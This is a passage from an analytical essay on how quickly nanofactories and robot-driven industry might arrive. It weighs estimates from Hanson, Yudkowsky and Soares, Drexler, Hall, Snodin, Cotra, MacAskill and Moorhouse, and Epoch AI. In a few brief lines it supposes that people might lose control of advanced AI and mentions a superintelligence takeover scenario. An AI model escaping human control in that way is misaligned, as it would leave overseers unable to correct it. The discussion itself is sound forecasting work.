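Keeping technology fixed makes the estimate conservative in one way, since better methods would speed up growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* estimates doubling times of four to eight months if builders redesign factories for robots and use the best production methods from any period since 1947. But Binder also assumes that the AI and robots needed to replace every worker already exist. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had shown very little about how likely it was.

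The most important consequence of fixed technology for nanofactories is that Binder's economy never needs a new generation of tools. It makes more and more of the machines that existed in 2017, none of which can make a fabricator.

### Rats, duckweed and solar panels

Living things suggest how fast physical copying could eventually become. Some bacteria double in hours, but Davidson and Hadshar doubt that anything so simple could be the basis of an industrial economy, and they compare robots to animals with brains instead. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the limit on how fast robots could double their numbers.

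Rats and flies, however, eat proteins and sugars made by other species, much as von Neumann's machine picks up finished parts. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Industrial Explosion* suggested duckweed, a tiny floating plant that can double in a day or two. It is a better comparison because it builds itself from sunlight, water, air and dissolved minerals. But duckweed doesn't have to make steel or transmit electricity, and its design has already evolved.

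Energy sets another limit. If a solar panel takes 100 units of energy to make and produces 10 a day, it needs ten days to produce the energy used to make it. An economy that ran on such panels couldn't double in less than about seven days, even if energy were the only constraint. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* applies this reasoning to very thin panels that only have to last a year. After allowing for power lines, factories and transport, it estimates that energy production could double in between ten days and a month. The estimate leaves out atomically precise manufacturing and depends on solar technology that nobody has yet used on a large scale.

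### When the doubling time keeps shrinking

Suppose automated factories start with a doubling time of one year, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. This is in the middle of Davidson and Hadshar's range.

| Doublings completed | Time per doubling in this stage | Years since the start | Capacity compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 year | 3.0 | 8 times |
| 6 | 6 months | 4.5 | 64 times |
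| 9 | 3 months | 5.25 | 512 times |
| 12 | 6.5 weeks | 5.6 | 4,096 times |
| 15 | 23 days | 5.8 | 33,000 times |
| 18 | 11 days | 5.9 | 262,000 times |

After 18 doublings, which take just under six years, the doubling time falls to 5.7 days. The factories would reach that doubling time in two years if it halved after every doubling, and in almost ten years if it halved after every five.

This is Zeno's Factory again, with years in place of hours. The stages take 3 years, 1.5 years, 9 months and so on, and their total never exceeds six years. Some other limit must take over before the end of year six, because otherwise the factories would have completed infinitely many doublings by then.

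One such limit is the supply of improved designs. The example needs six, each of which must halve the doubling time. Engineers have a year and a half between the first and the second, but only 34 days between the fifth and the sixth. In those 34 days they would have to learn from the fifth design, work out the sixth, test it and refit the factories.

Suppose each improved design takes two years to develop, and work on it can't begin until the previous one is running. The first still arrives in year three, but the second arrives in year five and the sixth in year 13. The doubling time falls below a week after 13 years instead of six.

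The number of machines grows almost as quickly as before, because the factories keep copying whichever design they have. They still complete 18 doublings in about 7.4 years, compared with 5.9 in the original example. They would reach other limits before the sixth design was ready. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that sunlight could power about 10¹⁴ humanoid robots, a billion times the number built by the time they wrote. A billionfold increase takes 30 doublings, which these factories would complete in year nine.

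Slow development therefore delays better machines much more than it delays large numbers of machines. We can largely ignore it in estimating when robots could outnumber people, but not in estimating when a nanofactory could arrive.

### More microscopes, same wear test

Copying can still help development by supplying test equipment. The reliability test that would take one microscope 40 years would take 1,024 microscopes two weeks. An industrial explosion could supply that many microscopes long before anyone had a fabricator.

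But if the test shows that the tool isn't reliable enough, the developer has 1,024 microscopes and no suitable tool, and chemists have to design and make another molecule. If the next tool has to survive six months of continuous use, developers can use the microscopes to observe wear on a thousand tools at once, but the test still takes six months. Copying multiplies a design that already works. Developers still have to find the next design, though the copies give them more equipment for the search.

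## How the dependence on earlier tools is used in forecasts

Forecasters cite the long chain of tools needed to build a nanofactory as support for three claims. The first is that nanofactories would take a long time to develop without advanced AI. The second is that they would take a long time even with it. The third, and strongest, is that AI can't change the physical world on a large scale until someone has built nanofactories. People often treat these as a single claim, but the evidence for each is different, and someone can reasonably accept one and reject the others.

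### The UberTool company

In a November 2008 blog post, the economist Robin Hanson asked readers to imagine themselves as investors considering a company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that help to improve one another. UberTool plans to keep the improvements to itself, use each better set of tools to make the next, and enter the market only when its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince them that the plan had even a tiny chance of success. His exchange with Yudkowsky over the following weeks became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

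The closest real case Hanson knew of was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools don't seem to have made the team much faster, even at improving its tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have saved the team. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

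Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could never have pulled ahead of the world, but gave a different reason. Engelbart's tools sped up only a small part of the work. If he expected better typing and editing to make a writer 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold the share of the work spent struggling with the typewriter, the real gain would be 2%. His team also got almost all its progress from outside, including its computer chips. If a team creates 1% of the progress it relies on, becoming 50% more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5%.

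This is the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law. Yudkowsky thought the result would be very different if the tool were a mind that could take over more and more of the outside world's intellectual work.

Yudkowsky then applied the idea to nanotechnology. A mature nanofactory could make its own machinery and collect its own energy, so its owner would depend much less on suppliers than Engelbart did. But he called self-replication "a very advanced capability" and expected it to arrive gradually. A machine might make 50% of itself, then 90%, then 99%, and still need one expensive computer chip from outside. If 25 countries were working on the problem and sharing some of their results, no country would suddenly have self-replicating machines while the others had nothing. By the time one had machines that could use raw materials from the environment, others would have machines that needed prepared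 feedstock.

He thought the change could be gradual mainly because design and engineering would remain difficult even after manufacturing was solved. When he read *Nanosystems*, he found Drexler's assumptions suitably cautious except on debugging. Drexler had assumed that any part that failed would fail visibly, immediately and without side effects.

Hanson was sceptical of the self-sufficient factory. He thought futurists tend to expect machines and communities to be far more independent than they turn out to be. Drexler's factory would have to fit the whole manufacturing process into one device, including quality control, waste management and error recovery, and Hanson thought that would take much better AI than existed at the time. He also saw no general law that production becomes more local. A group that makes everything itself gives up trade with specialists, who can often do each job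 more cheaply.

The dependence on earlier tools is a better argument against a lone inventor building a nanofactory than against the world as a whole building one soon. Hanson's evidence mostly concerns whether a small group could get far ahead of everyone else. AI systems that worked through the world's existing factories wouldn't need to be self-sufficient, and millions of them might supply the many small insights that Engelbart's team lacked.

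### Without advanced AI

Few people who have studied nanofactories expect them soon at the present pace. Hanson guessed in 2013 that technology of this kind was 100 to 300 years away. Ben Snodin, then a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, gave more detailed estimates in 2022. They covered any technology that used nanoscale machinery to make a wide range of products for $1,000 a kilogram or less, fast enough for a machine to produce its own weight in three days.

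He estimated a 1–2% chance that it would arrive by 2040 and before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as farming or the Industrial Revolution did.

80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, reports Snodin's overall estimate for 2040 as 4–5%. The other 3% covers the cases in which transformative AI comes first, and he got it by multiplying three guesses:

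- a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040
- a 50% chance that the technology is possible at all
- a 40% chance that somebody develops it between the arrival of transformative AI and 2040, if both of those hold

Snodin stressed that these numbers were rough and unstable, but they show how much his forecast depended on AI. His guesses imply a 20% chance of nanotechnology by 2040 if transformative AI arrives by then, and about 2% if it doesn't. Someone who accepted his other two numbers but put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 90% would get an 18% chance of nanotechnology instead of 3%. Even that is probably too low on those assumptions, because earlier AI would leave more years for the work.

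The main evidence for a long wait without AI is slow progress. Snodin guessed that researchers had come about 10% of the way in 35 years, though for much of that time hardly anyone was trying. But he also guessed that the world was spending $10–100 million a year on work fairly well aimed at the goal, mostly on scanning probe projects, including the one at Canadian Bank Note. Freitas's $900 million budget, spread over 16 years, averages about $56 million a year. If Snodin's spending guess is roughly right, the field has recently had about as much money per year as Freitas asked for in the early years of his plan, and it is still in the plan's first stage.

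Nanofactories would therefore probably take decades without advanced AI. But this forecast is becoming less useful, because AI has already removed one of the main obstacles on the protein route.

### With AI doing the research

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, who describes a vast population of superhuman AI agents that invent new technologies and build more powerful successors. "A year or two into this process", she expects them to have technologies such as molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light.

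The AI in Cotra's forecast keeps improving throughout that year or two, so the system that finishes the work may be far better than the one that began it. This makes her forecast more plausible than it would be for a fixed team of very good scientists, but the physical work still has to fit into the time available. If a nanofactory is ten tool generations away, each generation gets about five weeks in a one-year schedule and about ten in a two-year schedule. That has to cover all the building and testing that can't overlap. With three generations, each could take four to eight months.

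Yudkowsky and Soares give the best argument that this is possible. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they say their best guess is that the engineering "seems mostly like a cognitive challenge", and they don't expect the testing to take very long. A developer can choose among many routes and needs only one to work, so a list of routes that failed doesn't prove much. People designed unworkable aircraft for centuries before anyone built an aeroplane that flew.

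They also mention a case in which better design made the job much smaller. *Nanosystems* contains a rough sketch of a molecular arm that would have needed millions of atoms. Somebody later designed a similar machine with 2,596 atoms. If this smaller arm were made entirely of carbon pairs, a microscope that took seven minutes to place each pair could assemble it in a little over six days. The same microscope would take about 67 years to assemble the ten-million-atom arm in Hall's calculation.

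But the small arm exists only as a design, and a developer would still need to find reactions that could build it. A sequence of about 1,300 placements that each worked 93% of the time would almost never succeed without repairs. The aircraft comparison has a similar weakness, because having many possible routes helps less if they all pass through the same slow step. Every well-known route to a nanofactory eventually requires building stiff molecular machines and finding out how they fail.

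The disagreement is about how much of debugging a molecular machine is thinking. Debugging a computer program is mostly thinking, because the programmer can run the program again in seconds. Debugging a molecular machine could be just as quick if simulations reproduced its faults, but otherwise each attempt would require another physical machine. Yudkowsky's earlier complaint about the debugging in *Nanosystems* is therefore one of the better arguments against his later optimism about testing.

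Drexler also expects a long chain of tools, but he thinks "design will again be the bottleneck" and that AI will determine how fast development goes. The chain needn't take many years, since AI might get through each step quickly. His example in the AI Prospects article is protein design, where AI had measurements to learn from. No comparable measurements exist for the later materials and devices, because nobody has made them.

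Hall is much more pessimistic about early machines. In Foresight Institute's *The first nanofactories*, he replies to the futurist Michael Anissimov, who expected the first nanofactories to copy themselves and spread almost exponentially. Hall thinks they will be expensive experimental devices that skilled scientists will have to guide carefully through thousands of steps. He expects them to make things from only one kind of material and thinks they are very unlikely to copy themselves before they break down.

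Hall compares owning an early nanofactory to owning ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, in 1946. Very few people could get anything useful out of ENIAC, and decades of better computers followed. Even an advanced nanofactory would be of limited use without designs to run on it. Hall compares having one without designs to having a modern supercomputer in 1946 with no software, which the owner would have to program in binary using front-panel switches.

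His 200-hour Zeno's Factory doesn't contradict this, because the 200 hours start with all the designs ready, while the decades include the work of finding them. He expected fairly capable AI to exist by the time of the first nanofactory and to make design work faster and cheaper. So his ENIAC comparison is mainly a warning about the first machine and doesn't show that AI would need decades to improve it.

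Amodei (2024) and three of his critics all stress that factors other than intelligence limit progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that advanced AI will be transformative, but argue that how fast society changes will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by AI's abilities. They still link to Amodei's essay as an example of AI company heads predicting a century of progress in a few years. Someone can accept that these limits are real and still expect very fast progress, if the limits are weak enough.

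Organisational change probably matters more for the spread of nanofactories than for the invention of the first one, because a laboratory can test a new tool molecule without waiting for a whole industry to change its habits. The laboratory still needs money, equipment and permission to operate, which it can't get by thinking faster.

The table shows that these forecasters often start their clocks at different moments and have different machines in mind.

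| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Counting from | Time or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Molecular nanotechnology or something comparable | AI taking over research | A year or two |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Technology like that in *Nanosystems* | A superintelligence starting work | No figure, but only a short testing phase |
| Drexler | Large-scale atomically precise manufacturing | Today's protein design | A long chain at a pace set by AI |
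| Hall | Mature nanofactories | The first working nanofactory | Decades on the pattern of computers, less with AI |
| Snodin | Cheap, fast manufacturing by nanoscale machinery | 2022 | 4–5% by 2040 |
| Hanson | Roughly the same | 2013 | 100–300 years |

Hall and Cotra could both be right if AI built a crude nanofactory within two years and then took much longer to make it useful. Hanson's and Snodin's figures can't settle the disagreement between Hall and Cotra, because most of the uncertainty in a calendar date is about when the AI will arrive.

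Nobody has shown that nanofactories would take long to develop even with advanced AI, or that they would take only a year or two. Those who defend the short estimate have to explain how developers could finish each generation of tools in weeks or skip most generations. Sceptics have to name tests that would be needed however good the design was, and so far they have mostly named difficulties that existing teams ran into.

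### A century of progress in ten years

Some people reach short estimates by a more general argument. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They base this on growth in the amount of thinking that goes into research. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. Once AI systems can match human researchers, they expect AI's total research effort to grow at least fivefold a year, even on cautious assumptions.

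MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that making a century of progress in ten years would take a 600-fold increase in research effort. This estimate allows for researchers getting in one another's way and for new ideas becoming harder to find. If research effort grew fivefold a year for ten years, it would increase about ten-million-fold.

They know that research also needs experiments, equipment and physical work, and that some experiments have to happen one after another. To allow for this, they round the 600 up to 1,000 and multiply by ten. The resulting target of 10,000 is still only a thousandth of the increase they expect.

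They also reply to the objection that, with so much thought available, researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years choosing the most informative experiments, and investors would have strong reasons to pay for more equipment. Some fields could use simulations instead. Most importantly, they argue, overall progress depends on the average across fields, so a few slow ones wouldn't hold it back. Medicine and particle physics could stall while mathematics, computer science and computational biology advanced quickly.

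The tenfold allowance for physical work is a guess, and extra thinking can't always make up for a missing experiment. The argument is still quite strong when applied to average progress, but it can't be used to predict when a nanofactory will be built. Suppose technology consists of ten equally important fields, and AI makes nine of them 11 times faster but leaves the tenth at its old speed. Average progress is then ten times faster, so the world gets a century of progress in a decade, but the tenth field advances by only ten years.

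If a nanofactory needed 50 years of work at the old speed, that work would now take about four and a half years in one of the fast fields and still 50 in the slow field. A nanofactory would probably need results from several fields, in which case its date would depend on whichever result came last. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to be uneven and least explosive where experiments are slow or expensive. They list nanotechnology among the possible dangers of rapid progress but don't derive an arrival date for it.

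### Estimating one technology at a time

In July 2026 Epoch AI suggested a way to replace these general arguments. It split forecasts like Cotra's into two parts. In the first, AI that automates AI research becomes far better than human experts, which Epoch thinks is quite plausible. In the second, enough of these AIs can build extremely advanced technologies within a couple of years. Epoch argues that many people have studied how good the AIs might become, but very few have worked out how hard any particular technology would be to build.

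The proposed method has three steps. A researcher first picks one technology and defines it concretely, then states assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what physical equipment they control. Finally, the researcher estimates how long those AIs would need or what resources they would use. Changing the assumptions then shows which of them matter.

Epoch knew of only one public example, Binder's study of how quickly an economy with plenty of robot labour could expand solar power. It thinks economic growth is a poor substitute for such studies. Even if AI made the world economy a hundred times bigger, the growth wouldn't show whether anyone could make a nanofactory. Comparisons with fast-breeding animals have a similar problem, since people who disagree can choose different animals.

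Forecasts about nanofactories depend heavily on the definition. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people might describe a tiny machine as biotechnology, nanotechnology or something in between. One forecaster might count an engineered bacterium that makes a new material as a success, while another who is waiting for a desktop machine that builds diamond motors might consider it irrelevant. Phoenix's design would meet a strict definition, while Snodin's limits on cost and speed would allow other kinds of machine.

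Assumptions about equipment matter just as much. A forecast for a million AI designers with one microscope should differ greatly from one for the same designers with ten thousand microscopes and robots to prepare the samples. A researcher making such a forecast would have to list the tools that must exist before the first fabricator, the tests each tool needs, and which tests must wait for earlier results.

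Epoch AI suggests studying weaker AI first, in response to the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build molecular nanotechnology in a few years, then a billion smarter ones could too. This method works well for finding an upper bound on the time a superintelligence would need. If the expert-level AIs seem to need 30 years, however, a superintelligence might still find a faster route that the forecaster missed. The forecaster would at least learn what the superintelligence would have to do differently.

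Epoch also defends detailed studies of technologies that don't exist yet, which Drexler calls exploratory engineering. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could go fast enough for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke worked out how three satellites could relay signals around most of the world about 19 years early. Epoch admits that it chose successful examples and that counting the failures might make the record look much worse.

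Tsiolkovsky's equation and Clarke's plan showed through careful calculation what was possible, but neither gave the date of the first working machine. *Nanosystems* has the same limitation, because a time estimate depends mostly on the tools needed to make its machines. Epoch's method would be most useful for nanofactories if someone designed those tools as carefully as Drexler designed the finished machines. AI could do much of that design work now, before superintelligence exists.

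### Why transformation might come first

The claim that large physical change must wait for nanofactories is the weakest of the three. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide an industrial explosion into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots and other machines build more of themselves, and atomically precise manufacturing comes last. If the phases come in this order, most people would notice an enormous change well before the first nanofactory.

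The first two phases don't depend on new tool generations. Even if delays reduced the yearly doublings in Binder's model to five in a decade, physical production would grow to 32 times its original size, compared with about 1.3 times at 3% annual growth.

Drexler strongly disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about nanofactories, but neither side treats them as essential to its forecast. Drexler calls the technology he favours "less important than [it] might seem", because AI-driven progress in ordinary robotics, production and research leads in the same direction. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would probably develop something at least as powerful as nanotechnology, but they say their argument about the danger of superintelligence doesn't depend on it, and they left it out of the takeover scenario in their book.

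Biotechnology could also come first, since it can already use ribosomes to build proteins and has paying customers. AI-designed medicines and organisms could change health, farming or warfare without machines that position reactive molecules. But biotechnology has slow steps too, such as human drug trials, which have to wait for patients' bodies to respond.

The better objection to rapid transformation is that people and institutions may slow it, for reasons that have little to do with molecular tools. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI use in some areas lags decades behind invention, largely because of safety concerns. The objection applies to ordinary robots as much as to nanofactories. A town can delay rapid industrial growth by refusing permission for a new power station, however good the robots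 are.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra traced many disagreements about AI to differences over how much it will speed up science, infrastructure and manufacturing. Asking when someone expects nanofactories is a poor way to learn their view on this, because a person could think nanofactories are 50 years away and still expect robots to outnumber people in 15 years.

### Warning time and the value of a lead

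Snodin expected developers to need many years of visible work before they had advanced nanotechnology. He thought the field might come to look like AI does now, with large private projects and a lot of academic research. Even if a government tried to develop the technology in secret, informed people would probably notice that the relevant scientists had stopped publishing. 80,000 Hours also lists new companies as a likely warning sign.

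The Canadian work, which continued in private after papers stopped appearing in 2011, is a small test of this idea. Snodin, who was looking for signs of such work, knew about the project in 2022. A year later titotal, a scientist outside the field, had missed the signs and thought the field was nearly dead.

If AI helps developers build a chain of tools faster, observers get less warning from seeing the early ones. Suppose the chain has ten generations of tools that each take equally long to develop, and observers recognise what is happening when developers finish the third. If the whole chain takes 30 years, they have 21 years left to prepare. If it takes two years, they have about 17 months, which could be too short for governments to negotiate a treaty.

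This weakens the case for waiting until progress speeds up. Snodin recommended doing some basic work early and watching progress closely, with two or three people each spending at least half their time on it. He thought some of the preparation would also have to happen in order, since new researchers need time to learn the subject and develop its basic ideas. 80,000 Hours raises the opposite worry that if AI automates research first, it may change the world so much that plans made today no longer apply.

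The order in which technologies arrive determines which plans are worth making. If nanofactories came before transformative AI, they could hasten its arrival by producing cheaper and more powerful computers. Snodin's estimates implied that the reverse order was more likely by 2040, even though he gave transformative AI only a 16% chance of arriving by then. If AI came first, the people deciding how to control nanofactories would already have AI advisers and perhaps a much larger economy. They might also have lost control of the AI, in which case rules for nanofactories would make little difference.

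The value of a lead depends on how fast the leader can use it to build more machines. Phoenix's nanofactory could copy itself in as little as 15 hours. With enough raw material and energy, an owner who got one a week before anyone else could double the number about 11 times and have more than 2,000 by the time a rival had one. If factories took a year to double, the same week's lead would give an advantage of just over 1%.

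Those 2,000 nanofactories would be useful only if they were reliable and their owner had good product designs. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that a week might not be nearly enough without finished designs. He and Soares now argue that a lead of only months could be decisive for the first AI with this technology. They assume the AI could produce designs very quickly, so their estimate depends on how much testing new products would need, as well as on how fast the factories could copy themselves.

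Rivals may also be close behind. If several groups had machines that could make 90% or 99% of their own parts, the first group to reach 100% would gain less than it would without competitors. Its advantage would be greatest if the others lacked a part they couldn't buy or quickly learn to make.

A country could also gain a large lead from ordinary robots, long before the first nanofactory. If factories double every year, a country that starts a year early will have twice the industrial capacity of an equally large rival. Forethought suggests that an economy twice the size of a rival's could amount to 30 years of technological advantage, probably because an economy growing at a little over 2% a year takes about 30 years to double. The extra factories could build far more laboratories and test equipment, though they wouldn't automatically provide 30 years' worth of inventions. The leading country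 might then get through the remaining tool generations sooner than its rivals.
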